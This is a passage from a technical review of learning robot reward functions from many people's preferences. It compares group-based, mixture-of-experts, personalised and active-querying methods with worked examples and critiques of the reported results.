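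The program chooses each question using a sample of 100 plausible combinations of rewards and group sizes. It looks for six clips for which these combinations give confident but different predictions of how a user will rank them, because the answer will then rule out many of the combinations. If every combination gives a vague prediction, the answer will mostly reflect chance. The program picks one question at a time because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable.

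In simulations with pairs of artificial users, the error of the two-reward model fell over 15 rankings, while a single-reward model hardly improved. The researchers then recorded 351 clips of a real Fetch robot placing the banana, and 26 people ranked them online in 13 pairs. For each set of clips, the system picked one member of the pair at random to do the ranking, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the learning program had no information about who had answered. Each pair ranked 15 sets that the program had chosen, 15 random sets and 10 more for evaluation. With the chosen sets, the program learned faster early on and matched the final performance of random sets with about 10% less data. In a second study, 24 people were told either to land softly or to stay in the air, then ranked clips of a simulated lunar lander. In that study, the program needed about 35% less data with the chosen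 sets.

These savings come from how the questions were chosen, so they don't show that two rewards are better than one. Myers and colleagues tested that separately on the random questions. A model's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual rankings, so higher is better. Giving equal probability to all 720 possible orders of six clips would score −6.58.

| | One reward | Two rewards | Even guessing |
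|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | −8.23 | −5.91 | −6.58 |
| Banana on a shelf | −5.21 | −4.70 | −6.58 |

The difference is clear for the lander but could be due to chance for the banana ($p = 0.11$), the study where people's own preferences differed. With 13 pairs, the test could easily miss a real benefit. The single-reward baseline was also weak. It added up the features of each top-ranked clip, scaled the result to a fixed length and ignored the rest of the ranking. On the lander it did worse than guessing, which a properly fitted pooled reward should not do. Nobody trained the real arm on the learned rewards, so the study shows how well the rewards predict rankings, but not whether people would like the resulting motions.

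### PREC: groups from a few ratings per person

Kim and colleagues use each user's identity and assign each user to a single group. Their method, PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering), works offline and needs only good/bad ratings of single segments. It mainly addresses the problem that each user gives very few ratings.

The program first trains an encoder, a network that turns each state and action into 128 numbers. The encoder learns to predict how the state will change in the next step. Because this requires no ratings, the encoder can learn from everyone's segments without being affected by label errors. The program then freezes the encoder and adds a small reward network for each group. A segment's score is the average of its step rewards, and the logistic function turns the score into the chance of a "good" rating.

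The sorting follows expectation-maximization (EM) with two changes. Each user is assigned entirely to the group whose reward best explains their ratings, instead of belonging partly to several. When the program refits a group's reward, it gives members' ratings a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0.05. Kim and colleagues call this leaky EM. Without the outside ratings, the reward for a small group could fit its members' few ratings too closely, which would distort the next round of sorting.

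The leak affects the smallest groups most. Among 30 users with equal numbers of labels, outsiders supply 5% of the total weight in a group of 15 but 31% in a group of three. If Ben is alone in his group, the other 29 people together outweigh him by 1.45 to 1. If the same rule were applied to pairwise labels in the cup comparison, with 27 people like Ana and three like Ben, the reward for Ben's group would put segment B ahead by 0.67 instead of 1.9. With 29 people like Ana and only one like Ben, the reward for his group would put segment A ahead by 0.11. The leak protects a small group from its members' errors, but it does so by moving the group's reward towards the majority's, so a designer with a very small minority may want to lower the leak in the final rounds.

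Kim and colleagues prove that neither step of leaky EM can lower a measure of fit if the assumed group sizes stay fixed. The measure therefore converges, but the groups may still be wrong.

### How well PREC sorts scripted users

The tests used 30 scripted users and four simulated robots that run, walk or hop. Each user had three weights that added up to 1, for features such as a steady posture, a regular gait and low energy use. A user rated a segment "good" if its weighted score was above 0.5. All users had the same threshold, so the tests did not include strict or lenient raters, who could end up in the wrong groups.

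To judge the sorting, the researchers used the silhouette score. For user $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other members of the same group and $b_i$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The user's score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

which is close to 1 for someone well inside a distinct group, 0 for someone on the border and negative for someone who would fit better elsewhere. Kim and colleagues measured distances between the users' true weights, which the program never saw. Each user gave 50 ratings, and the scores are averages over the four robots.

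| Number of groups | Best other method | PREC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

With five groups, the strongest alternatives estimated each person's preferences separately and then sorted the estimates. They also had the three true features, which PREC did not. Kim and colleagues attribute PREC's advantage to pooling ratings while it sorts, so it never relies on one person's 50 ratings alone. This makes sense, but estimating three weights from 50 ratings is not especially hard when the features are known, and a better-tuned alternative might have come closer. PREC's lead with five groups was 0.38 on the four-legged robot and 0.11 on the two-legged walker. With two groups, PREC was slightly behind on the walker.

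### Three measures of how well the policies serve people

Sorting people neatly is useful only if the robot then behaves as they want. Kim and colleagues trained one policy on each group's reward, let each user's group policy run, and scored the resulting behaviour with that user's own weights. If $u_i$ is the score for user $i$, the three welfare measures are:

| Measure | Calculation | What raises it |
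|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i$ | Any gain, whoever gets it |
| Worst-off | Mean of the lowest 30% of scores | Gains for the least satisfied |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_i u_i\right)^{1/N}$ | Any gain, but more for people with low scores |

If one policy gives Ana 0.9 and Ben 0.3 and another gives both 0.6, the means are equal. The geometric mean is 0.52 for the first and 0.60 for the second, so it favours the more even result. Among 30 users, the worst-off measure averages nine people, so one badly served person can still go unnoticed.

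In these tests, each user rated 50 segments on the hopping and two-legged robots and 100 on the other two. When the labels had no errors, PREC with three or five groups scored higher than every alternative on all four robots and all three measures. The alternatives included a plain pooled reward, Xue and colleagues' steadier pooled reward, and methods that learn something separate about each user. PREC with two groups usually did well too, but less consistently.

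Kim and colleagues then added the five types of error from B-Pref, adapted to single ratings, at two levels that altered 16% and 28% of the labels. PREC largely kept its advantage at both levels. They plot these results but give no numerical values, so the size of the advantage is harder to judge than the trend.

The noise was fairly harsh for a fifth of the labels, which the program drew at random with a probability that depended on how far the segment's score was from the threshold. Since scores range from 0 to 1, even the best possible segment then had only a 62% chance of a "good" rating at the lower noise level. The program drew errors independently for each label, so they tend to cancel when similar users share a reward. Someone who misread the instructions, however, would make the same error throughout, and PREC could easily place a few such people in a separate group.

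Removing parts of the method shows how much each part contributes. The figures for the worst-off users are averages over the versions with two, three and five groups.

| | Cheetah | Four-legged | Hopper | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.574 | 0.165 | 0.585 | 0.481 |
| Without the leak | 0.565 | 0.146 | 0.553 | 0.364 |
| Without the pretrained encoder | 0.545 | 0.141 | 0.510 | 0.425 |
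| Without either | 0.555 | 0.132 | 0.564 | 0.188 |

The full method is best throughout, with the largest gain on the two-legged walker. On the cheetah and the hopper, removing only the encoder gave worse results on all three measures than removing both parts, although Kim and colleagues write that removing both gives the weakest version. On those two robots, the leak helped only together with the pretrained encoder. On the other two, it raised the scores of the worst-off users even without the encoder. Their table also lists a geometric mean of 0.421 and a mean of 0.413 for one version on the four-legged robot. A geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary mean of the same scores, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. On that robot, even the full method left the worst-off users with a score of only 0.165.

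### When a few policies are enough

Kim and colleagues varied the number of ratings per person from 10 to 500 on the hopping robot. With 10 to 50 ratings, group rewards did much better than personal rewards. With 500, personal rewards had the highest mean and geometric mean, as one would expect once each person gives enough data to average out their own errors.

The pooled reward was best or nearly best for the worst-off users when labels were scarce, but its performance for them fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to increasingly conflicting labels. A designer who cares most about the least satisfied people and has only a few ratings from each person may therefore be safer with a simple pooled policy.

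Kim and colleagues also argue that the burden of validating each policy makes a small set preferable even when there are plenty of labels. With 30 users, personal policies would need 30 validations, while PREC would need two to five. The deployer chooses $K$ to suit the regulations. The argument is reasonable for an exoskeleton, where a bad gait can injure someone, but weaker for a robot whose policies differ only in where it waits. Kim and colleagues did not estimate how burdensome a validation is, so they can't say how much satisfaction would be worth giving up to avoid one.

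They leave real users and physical robots to future work. Their population is also simple, with three weights per person. Real people may care about unlisted features, and they may not form groups at all.

### Four reward experts that never see the annotator

*PrefMoE* also replaces the single reward network with several, but it divides up the work differently. Its name refers to a mixture of experts, a network design in which several sub-networks, called experts, process the same input and another network, the router, decides how much each one counts. The four experts share earlier layers that track how states and actions develop over time. Each expert $k$ then produces its own reward $r_t^k$ for step $t$, and the final reward is

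$$r_t(\text{segment}) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\text{segment})\, r_t^k(\text{segment}).$$

The router uses the whole segment to calculate the weights $g_k$, which are positive and add up to 1. A balancing term in the training loss penalises unequal average use of the experts. Without it, the router sent nearly everything to one expert within 1,000 passes through the data.

The router's only input is the segment, so it gives the same weights whether Ana or Ben labels the cup comparison, and each segment has one reward. With equal numbers of people like each of them, the best-fitting gap is −0.14, as for any other pooled reward. The experts can represent criteria that change with the situation, such as speed in open space and clearance near a laptop, but not two people who want different things in the same situation. *PrefMoE* nevertheless describes the experts as capturing different annotators'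 criteria.

It may still be a better pooled reward. The tests used the crowd labels that Yuan and colleagues collected for the walking and maze tasks, and labels from ten annotators for the robot-arm tasks. The version with one expert is an existing model, so the comparison is fairly direct. All results are averages over five training runs.

| | One expert | Four experts |
|---|---|---|
| Six locomotion datasets, average as published | 77.4 | 84.3 |
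| The same, recalculated from the six rows | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Large maze | 36.8 | 44.8 |
| Medium maze | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Five robot-arm tasks, success rate | 73.4% | 74.6% |

The published average gain for locomotion is 6.9 points, but the individual rows give 6.1. The discrepancy is bigger for the medium maze, antmaze-medium-play. According to the text, one expert narrowly beats four there because a simpler maze gives annotators less to disagree about, but in the table four experts lead by 4.7 points. Either the text or the table must be wrong, and if it is the text, there is no narrow win for one expert to explain.

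One expert did better at opening a door (80.8% against 74.7%) and about as well at closing a window. *PrefMoE* also explains these results by saying that annotators agreed on what mattered in those tasks. That may be right, but the paper doesn't report how much annotators agreed on any task. Overall, the gain on the robot-arm tasks is smaller than the spread between training runs.

In the experiment that raised the number of annotators from 10 to 100, the one-expert and four-expert models scored about the same with 10 annotators. As more annotators were added, the four-expert model's score hardly changed, while the one-expert model's score fell sharply. *PrefMoE* interprets this as evidence that additional experts capture additional kinds of preference.

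Since the router can't tell annotators apart, something else must explain at least part of the four experts' advantage. Four experts have more parameters than one, and averaging several networks tends to smooth out errors. In the paper's test with randomly flipped labels, each additional 10% of flips lowered the score by about 3.4 points with four experts and 6.8 with one. Random flips don't reflect anyone's preferences, so this result suggests that the experts help for reasons other than separating annotators. The filtering method RIME lost even less for each additional 10%, about 2.5 points, but it started from a much lower score. Comparing the four experts with an average of four separately trained single-expert models would help show whether the routing matters.

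These scores also come from the benchmarks' own rewards. They can measure whether a policy runs faster or reaches the goal more often, but not whether the people who disagreed would each be happier with it. Of the three studies, only the banana study fitted separate rewards to real people's own differing preferences, and its result on that point was inconclusive.

### How many groups, and who fits none of them

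A mixture model with more groups can always fit the existing labels at least as well as one with fewer, so we can't tell from the fit alone how many groups there are. Suppose everyone in a crowd has Ana's weights and labels ten comparisons like the cup one. By luck, about 38% of them will choose the faster segment nine or ten times. A program set to find two groups can put these people in one group and everyone else in the other, with fitted gaps of 2.6 and 1.0. This split is stable because each person is already in the group that best explains their labels, even though everyone has the same weights.

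New labels would expose the mistake, because both groups would choose the faster segment 80% of the time. A designer can run the same check on existing data by holding back some of each person's labels, fitting models with one, two, three and more groups to the rest, and comparing how well each predicts the held-back labels. The criterion that Chhan and colleagues used with their voting weights serves the same purpose by penalising unnecessary groups.

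Myers and colleagues tested what happens when a model assumes the wrong number of groups. They generated artificial data from five rewards and fitted models with one, three, five and seven rewards. The models with five and seven predicted new rankings best, and only the single-reward model was significantly worse than the others. Assuming too many groups therefore did little harm in that test, but in robotics an extra group can mean another policy to train and validate, and fewer labels for each group.

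In PREC, by contrast, $K$ is the number of policies the deployer has the resources to validate, whether or not people fall into that many groups. If preferences vary smoothly from one person to the next, the groups are just a convenient way to divide people up, like clothing sizes. It then makes more sense to judge a choice of $K$ by the welfare measures than to look for the true number of groups.

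A group may also reflect how carefully people answered instead of what they want. If some annotators press keys at random, a mixture model may fit their answers best with a reward that scores all segments about the same. A policy trained on that reward would be optimized for tiny differences in reward that arose by chance. Before training a policy for such a group, a designer should check whether its members can answer clear-cut questions correctly.

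Some users fall between groups. Suppose Cara has a weight of 2.5 on speed and 2.5 on clearance, exactly halfway between Ana and Ben. On the cup comparison, she slightly prefers segment B and chooses A 44% of the time. If the program knows only Ana's and Ben's rewards and Cara answers ten such comparisons, it assigns her to Ana's group 46% of the time and to Ben's 54%. Either way, she gets a policy made for someone with stronger views than hers.

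More labels from Cara don't solve this. After 100 comparisons, the program would assign over 95% probability to one group or the other about five times in six. It only compares how well the two rewards explain her labels, so with many labels, even a small accidental surplus in one direction produces high confidence. High confidence in a person's group is therefore no evidence that the group's reward suits them. The designer has to check how well that reward predicts the person's own held-back labels, and both rewards would predict Cara's poorly.

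A third group would help Cara if enough people share her preferences. If not, a blend of the two group rewards would serve her better than either one, because the average of Ana's and Ben's weights is exactly what she wants. But the blend is a new reward that needs its own policy, which loses some of the saving from grouping users.

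## Learning a reward for each user

Cara's weights lie halfway between Ana's and Ben's, so neither group's reward describes what she wants. A personal reward would suit her, and one for Ben would suit him even if nobody else in the data worried about laptops. But one person gives few labels, so most methods for learning personal rewards also use other people's data.

### Why a few labels are not enough on their own

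Suppose Ben answers three comparisons like the one with the cup. There is a 66% chance that he chooses B all three times. If he does, a program that fits a reward to those three labels alone can't find a best value for the gap between the rewards of A and B, because widening the gap in B's favor always makes the labels more probable. B is also both slower and farther from the laptop, so the labels fit more than one explanation: Ben may value clearance, or he may simply dislike speed.

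A neural reward model can be wrong in many more ways because it has many more parameters to fit. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) use a network with three layers of 256 units and more than 130,000 parameters. They note that PEBBLE, which fits its reward from scratch, has needed up to 50,000 scripted labels for some robot-arm tasks.

Other people's labels help by showing which preferences are common. Suppose one number $z$ describes each person, with a weight of $2.5-1.5z$ on speed and $2.5+1.5z$ on clearance. Ana's $z$ is −1, Cara's is 0 and Ben's is 1. Across all earlier users, $z$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the cup comparison, a person chooses B with probability $\sigma(0.25+1.65z)$.

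Before Ben answers anything, the best guess is the average user. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to values of $z$ that explain his answers:

$$p(z\mid \text{answers}) \propto p(z)\prod_m P(y_m\mid z).$$

| Ben's answers so far | Estimated weight on speed | Estimated weight on clearance | Predicted chance of B next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 54% |
| B | 1.7 | 3.3 | 69% |
| B, B | 1.3 | 3.7 | 77% |
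| B, B, B | 1.1 | 3.9 | 81% |
| B, B, B, A | 1.9 | 3.1 | 69% |
| Ben's true values | 1.0 | 4.0 | 87% |

The first answer moves the estimate about halfway to Ben's weights. After three answers it is very close to them, but this is partly luck, because the standard deviation for each weight has fallen only from 1.5 to about 1.1. If Ben then chooses A, as he does 13% of the time, the estimate moves back to slightly closer to the average user than it was after his first answer.

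### A learned vector for each known user

In that example, somebody already knew how people differ, but a program can learn this with an identity embedding. Each user $i$ gets a vector $e_i$, a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input: $r(s,a,e_i)$. For each label, the program uses the labeler's vector to predict the answer with the Bradley–Terry model, then adjusts both the network and that vector to reduce the error. It uses everyone's labels to train the network but only Ben's to train his vector. People who answer alike tend to end up with similar vectors.

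A new user has no vector yet, so the designer can start with the average vector, freeze the network and fit only the vector to the user's first labels. This is far easier than fitting the whole network because the vector contains only a handful of numbers. But unless the designer adds a penalty for unusual values, Ben's three answers for B will again push his vector as far as training allows.

Kim and colleagues tried an identity embedding on their 30 scripted users, adapting one that Deng and colleagues had proposed for language data in 2023. With only 50 or 100 ratings per user, the embedding did worse than PREC's group rewards. They attribute this to undertrained vectors. The network was also trained on only 30 users, too few to show much about how preferences vary.

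### Variational preference learning

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the lookup with an encoder, a network that estimates $z$ from a person's labelled comparisons. A new user then doesn't need a separate training run. The encoder approximates in one pass the calculation done with Bayes' rule in the table. Here $z$ is a list of 8 to 32 numbers whose meaning the model learns during training.

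Training repeats four steps. The program takes a set $D_i$ of labelled comparisons from one user. The encoder turns the set into a bell curve $q(z\mid D_i)$, with a mean and a spread for each number in $z$. The program draws a sample of $z$ from that curve. Finally, the reward model scores each state with $z$ as an extra input, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts the user's labels from those scores:

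$$P(A\succ B\mid z)=\sigma\big(r(A,z)-r(B,z)\big).$$

Here A and B are single states. For longer segments, the same formula works with total rewards.

The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_i)}\big[\log P(y\mid A,B,z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is small when the sampled $z$ lets the reward model predict the user's labels. The second term is a KL penalty like the one Xue and colleagues used, but here it keeps the estimate of $z$ near a prior $p(z)$ that describes the whole population. When $\beta$ is 1, minimising the loss maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the labels. Computing the exact probability would require averaging over every possible $z$, which is infeasible for a neural network.

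For a single number and a standard bell curve as the prior, an estimate with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ has a penalty of

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\big(\mu^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2\big).$$

After Ben's three answers for B, Bayes' rule gives a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the penalty is 0.54. If the encoder output the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty would be 2.25. The KL term thus discourages confident estimates based on three labels. If the answers reveal nothing about a person, the lowest-loss estimate is the prior.

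In the robot tests, Poddar and colleagues let the program learn the prior's mean and spread too, which made training more stable. They also repeatedly raised $\beta$ from 0 to 1 during training.

Next they train one policy for everyone. The program draws values of $z$ from the prior, scores stored robot data with $r(s,z)$, and trains a policy that receives $z$ along with the state. When a new user answers some comparisons, the encoder estimates their $z$ and the policy uses it. Cara can therefore get behaviour between Ana's and Ben's without training a new policy.

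### Putting everyone's rewards on one scale

Differences in reward scale cause a problem when users share a policy, but not when each user has a separate one. Someone with weights of 2 on speed and 8 on clearance has the same priorities as Ben but answers more consistently, and their reward gap on the cup comparison is 3.8 instead of 1.9. If one policy learns from both rewards, errors on the larger one count for more. Scripted users who never make mistakes are an extreme case, because their fitted gaps grow until training stops. Poddar and colleagues found very different scales for different values of $z$.

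Their solution is to replace each raw reward with a predicted win rate against a sample $C$ of 1,000 stored states:

$$\tilde r(s,z)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s'\in C}\sigma\big(r(s,z)-r(s',z)\big).$$

This is a Borda count for one person and always lies between 0 and 1. It keeps that person's ranking of single states but can change which whole motion scores best. If passing near the laptop already loses to almost every other state, passing directly over it can't score much lower, even if Ben finds it far worse.

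In the maze task, these win rates worked better than the alternatives, and dividing each person's rewards by their average failed badly. On a robot-arm task where the stored data contained no poor attempts, dividing by the largest reward worked about as well as using win rates.

### Four simulated tasks and two kinds of text

Poddar and colleagues tested variational preference learning on language data and four simulated control tasks, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a method designed for language models.

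| Task | What the simulated users disagreed about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A point moving through a maze | Which goal to reach, out of two or ten | With two goals, close to a policy that was told the goal |
| A robot arm moving a box on a table | Which of two places to put it | More successful than pooled rewards |
| A mobile robot relocating a bowl | How to rank five places in a home | More successful than pooled rewards, also with 100 users |
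| A mobile robot tidying a kitchen | Whether to sort by material or by function | Matched users' wishes if it asked enough questions |

Poddar and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation with scripted users, and they plot success rates averaged over five runs. In the last two tasks, the program only chose a location and ready-made routines moved the robot, so only the maze and arm tasks tested learned motion. The scripted users mostly fell into a few sharply different types, which made them easier to identify than people whose weights vary smoothly.

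For the language results, the table shows exactly how often each reward model, built on the small language model GPT-2, predicted a simulated user's choice between two texts.

| Dataset | Pooled reward | Distributional preference learning | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, only pairs that divide users | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two users, one who values helpfulness and one honesty | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
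| Four users who each value a different quality | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

For the two-user dataset, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the users agreed. A single reward can't do better than 50% on such data, so the lead of 25 points overstates the benefit for people who agree about most things. With four users the lead was only 8 points. When all the labels came from one user, the personalised and pooled models were equally accurate, at about 77%. The method kept its lead when a quarter of the answers it used to identify a user were wrong. These tests provide little evidence about the KL penalty, though, because its weight $\beta$ was 0 for the two- and four-user datasets.

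In the four-user language dataset, the method trains on about 7,500 preference pairs labelled by each simulated user, but it needs only two to eight answers to identify a user. Chhan and colleagues write that it needs 7,500 pairs per user, which overstates what a new user must provide by a factor of about a thousand.

The method still needs a lot of training data. Poddar and colleagues used 5,000 labelled sets for the maze and 10,000 for the arm. Each set has at least two comparisons, so that is at least 10,000 and 20,000 labels. When Kim and colleagues adapted the method to their walking robots, they had at most 3,000 ratings. It did worse than group rewards, and they say they had too few labels to determine a user's $z$. The encoder was also trained on few users, which gave it few examples of how answers relate to preferences, and this may matter just as much.

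### Adapting a pretrained reward in a few steps

Another way to use earlier data is to find a good starting point for the reward network and then adjust all of its weights. Hejna and Sadigh do this with meta-learning, which trains a network to learn quickly. Let $\psi$ be the network's weights, $D_i$ the labels from earlier problem $i$, and $\alpha$ a step size. Pretraining chooses

$$\psi^* = \arg\min_\psi \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi\mathcal{L}(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big).$$

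The inner part takes one training step on an earlier problem, and the outer loss measures how well the network predicts that problem's labels after the step. A good starting point is one from which a single step greatly improves the predictions. When new labels arrive, the program restarts from $\psi^*$ and adapts the network to all the new labels collected so far, so errors from an earlier fit do not carry over.

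In the cup example, the network would be just the two weights. If both start at 2.5, one step of size 2 on a single answer for B changes the speed weight to 2.1 and the clearance weight to 3.0.

However, the earlier problems in Hejna and Sadigh's study are different tasks, such as opening a window, not different people. They pretrained on ten robot-arm tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 scripted comparisons per variation, 1.5 million in total. On six new tasks, 200 to 2,500 scripted labels, about a twentieth of what PEBBLE had used, were then enough for near-perfect success in almost every case.

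That made human labelling practical. One experienced user trained policies on four simulated tasks with between 36 and 100 answers each, counting skipped questions, in sessions that took from 22 minutes to about an hour, including waiting time. Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, repeated one task with 48 answers, and each of the four got a better policy than with PEBBLE. Performance fell when less than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. The program adjusts the reward until it reproduces 95% of the labels, so it probably learns many of the user's mistakes too.

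Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation with scripted labels and moved them to a real arm. With their method, the arm stopped an average of about 6 centimetres from its target, compared with 10 to 13 centimetres for PEBBLE. Both averages were outside the 2.5 centimetres that the researchers defined as success.

To personalise a robot, a designer could pretrain a reward on earlier users, treating each as a separate task, and then adapt it to Ben. This seems reasonable, but Hejna and Sadigh didn't test it. Pretraining can also steer the robot wrong. On their door-closing task, the pretrained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, although pushing the door would have worked. They expect training from scratch to do better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones, and the same is probably true for a person with unusual preferences.

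*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses comparisons to adapt a policy to a new task, with questions designed so that it still works when some answers are wrong. In simulated tests, the method needed less feedback than others and was less affected by errors. Hejna and Sadigh argue that adapting the policy directly is harder than adapting a reward, which needs only ordinary supervised learning.

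### Weights on objectives that people can name

If a designer can list what people care about, each user can be described by weights on that list, instead of by hidden numbers that have to be discovered. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) trained one policy to search simulated houses for an object under many random weightings of five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. The policy takes the weights as input, so personalising it means finding the user's five weights, which add up to 1.

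People could supply the weights by controlling the robot once, comparing its trajectories or writing an instruction for ChatGPT to translate. Hwang and colleagues also tried a new comparison between two groups of trajectories, each made with its own weights, to make the contrast easier to see. They measured how similar the resulting weights were to those chosen by experts, where 1 means the same proportions. They then gave evaluators a scenario and two trajectories, one made for that scenario and one made for another, and asked which suited it better.

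| What the user provides | Similarity to expert weights | Evaluators chose the intended trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 56% |
| 50 comparisons of single trajectories | 0.36 | 55% |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 65% |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 59% |
| One written instruction | 0.61 | 60% |

All three comparison methods show the user 100 trajectories, so the group versions require fewer answers but no less viewing. The poor score for single trajectories shows that even a model with only five weights can be fitted badly from too few labels. Equal weights on all five objectives would score at least 0.45 against any expert's choice, so the weights fitted from 50 comparisons were worse than equal weights, which need no user input. The fitted weights were also as concentrated as the measure allows, which suggests that the program put all the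 weight on one objective. With 500 comparisons, the similarity reached 0.90.

The evaluators' choices were not far above the 50% expected by chance. People also answered questions based on five invented scenarios, such as searching quietly while a child sleeps. The study therefore shows how well the method conveys a described preference, but not whether it finds a person's own. Hwang and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed and can be expressed as a weighted sum.

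### Telling the robot what hurts

A weighted sum may be a poor fit for physical care, where no gain in speed should make up for pressing on a sore shoulder. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead learns an order of priority for the objectives. When a robot arm washes someone in bed, it may touch several body parts at once, and easing the pressure on one can raise it on another. The controller satisfies the first objective on its list, then uses any remaining freedom of movement for the next.

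The starting point comes from a survey of 98 other people, aged 32 to 77, many with disabilities or limited mobility. They used a map of 37 body regions to show where they would accept a robot's touch. Madan and colleagues set each body part's force limit at 70% of a published pain limit, then reduced it for regions that fewer people chose. A region chosen half as often as the most popular one gets 35% of its pain limit. This is cautious, but people may avoid a region because it is private, even if it is not especially sensitive to force.

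The system then adjusts the priority order using the user's own remarks. For example, it treats "My stomach hurts a bit" as a request to slightly reduce the force on the abdomen. The arm moves away, a program tests new priority orders on a simulated copy of the person and robot, and the arm resumes with the improved order. In simulated bed baths with three scripted users, this method exceeded comfort limits less often than keeping the survey's average order.

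Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the system on a real arm, and seven preferred it to a simpler rule that reordered the priorities whenever a force was too high. In a separate study, 10 of 11 people preferred describing their discomfort in words to giving a change in force in newtons, and they found it less demanding. They were aged 21 to 28, so the people most likely to need a bed bath have not yet tested the system.

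Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) write in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* that long series of comparisons can physically and mentally exhaust people with severe motor impairments. Their system takes ordinary spoken or written reactions instead. A language model uses a framework from occupational therapy to interpret these reactions in terms of physical and psychological needs, then turns them into a decision tree, a set of if–then rules for the robot. A language model also checks the code for structural safety problems before the robot uses it.

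In a simulated meal preparation study with ten adults with paralysis, the system significantly reduced participants' workload compared with traditional methods. Occupational therapists judged that the resulting policies were safe and matched the users' preferences. A therapist can read a rule such as "keep the cup away from the laptop" far more easily than a vector of 32 numbers. But a clear rule can still come from a misunderstanding, so the user should confirm it too.

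### What personal rewards cost

A newcomer may need to give only a few answers, provided the earlier data includes people like them. Suppose the earlier users' weights centre on Ana's instead of Cara's. If they vary as widely as before, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for each weight, about two answers from Ben move the most probable estimate halfway from Ana's weights to his. If nearly all the earlier users resemble Ana, with a standard deviation of 0.45, Ben needs to give about 22 answers to move it that far. His answers may never do so if the reward network has not learned to use clearance at all. As with group rewards, a designer can check for this with answers held back from the fit.

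Preferences also change. When Ben chose A after three answers for B, he may have made a mistake or he may have bought a cover for the laptop, and the program can't tell which from that answer alone. Giving old answers less weight lets the estimate follow a real change, but it also discards evidence, so Ben has to answer more questions. Madan and colleagues' system keeps learning during use because comfort depends on posture, clothing and fatigue.

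Personalisation creates a privacy problem too, because a vector that predicts Ben's answers contains information about him. In a care robot, a record of comfort limits could reveal where someone is in pain. Variational preference learning requires training labels to be grouped by person, but it doesn't require each person's identity. A newcomer's robot could run the encoder locally and delete the answers afterwards, although the estimated $z$ would remain.

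One policy that serves everyone is easier to store than 30 separate ones, but it still has to be tested with different weights because its performance can change with them. Hwang and colleagues' policy found its object 60% of the time with equal weights, 68% when users favoured exploring the house and 50% when they favoured safety. Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised system might serve a user with harmful aims, and suggest letting designers rule out personalisation for some topics. For a robot, designers could set a maximum speed or force that no preference can raise. To keep testing manageable, they could also test only a limited set of values of $z$ and give each user the nearest one, but people like Cara would again fall between the available choices.

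## Choosing which comparison to ask and whom to ask

A new user may answer only a few comparisons before losing patience, so the choice of comparisons matters. In active querying, a program uses what it has learned so far to pick the next comparison, instead of drawing one at random. When there are several annotators, it can also pick who answers.

### What makes a comparison informative

The program keeps a sample of $M$ reward models that all fit the labels so far. For a candidate comparison, model $m$ gives a probability $p_m$ that the annotator will choose the first segment. The expected information gain from asking is

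$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy $H$ measures, in bits, how unpredictable an answer is. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the reward were known, because people make errors. The difference is how much information an answer would give about the reward.

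Suppose the program is unsure whether a user has Ana's weights or Ben's, with equal odds.

| Comparison | Ana chooses the first | Ben chooses the first | Entropy of the average prediction | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup comparison | 80% | 13% | 0.997 bits | 0.36 bits |
| Two nearly identical motions | 51.5% | 48.5% | 1 bit | below 0.001 bits |
| An upright cup and a spilled one | 95% | 95% | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |

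A program that picked the comparison with the highest entropy would choose the two nearly identical motions, which is the same mistake as asking a passenger to compare 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour. Maximizing information gain would lead it to choose the cup comparison instead, because the two candidate rewards predict opposite answers with high confidence.

The usual shortcut for neural networks is ensemble disagreement. The program trains several reward models from different random starts, checks which segment each one scores higher, and chooses the comparison on which the models are most evenly split. This is easy to compute, but it ignores how confident each model is. Ana's and Ben's rewards split one to one on both the cup comparison and the nearly identical motions, so the shortcut rates the two comparisons equally.

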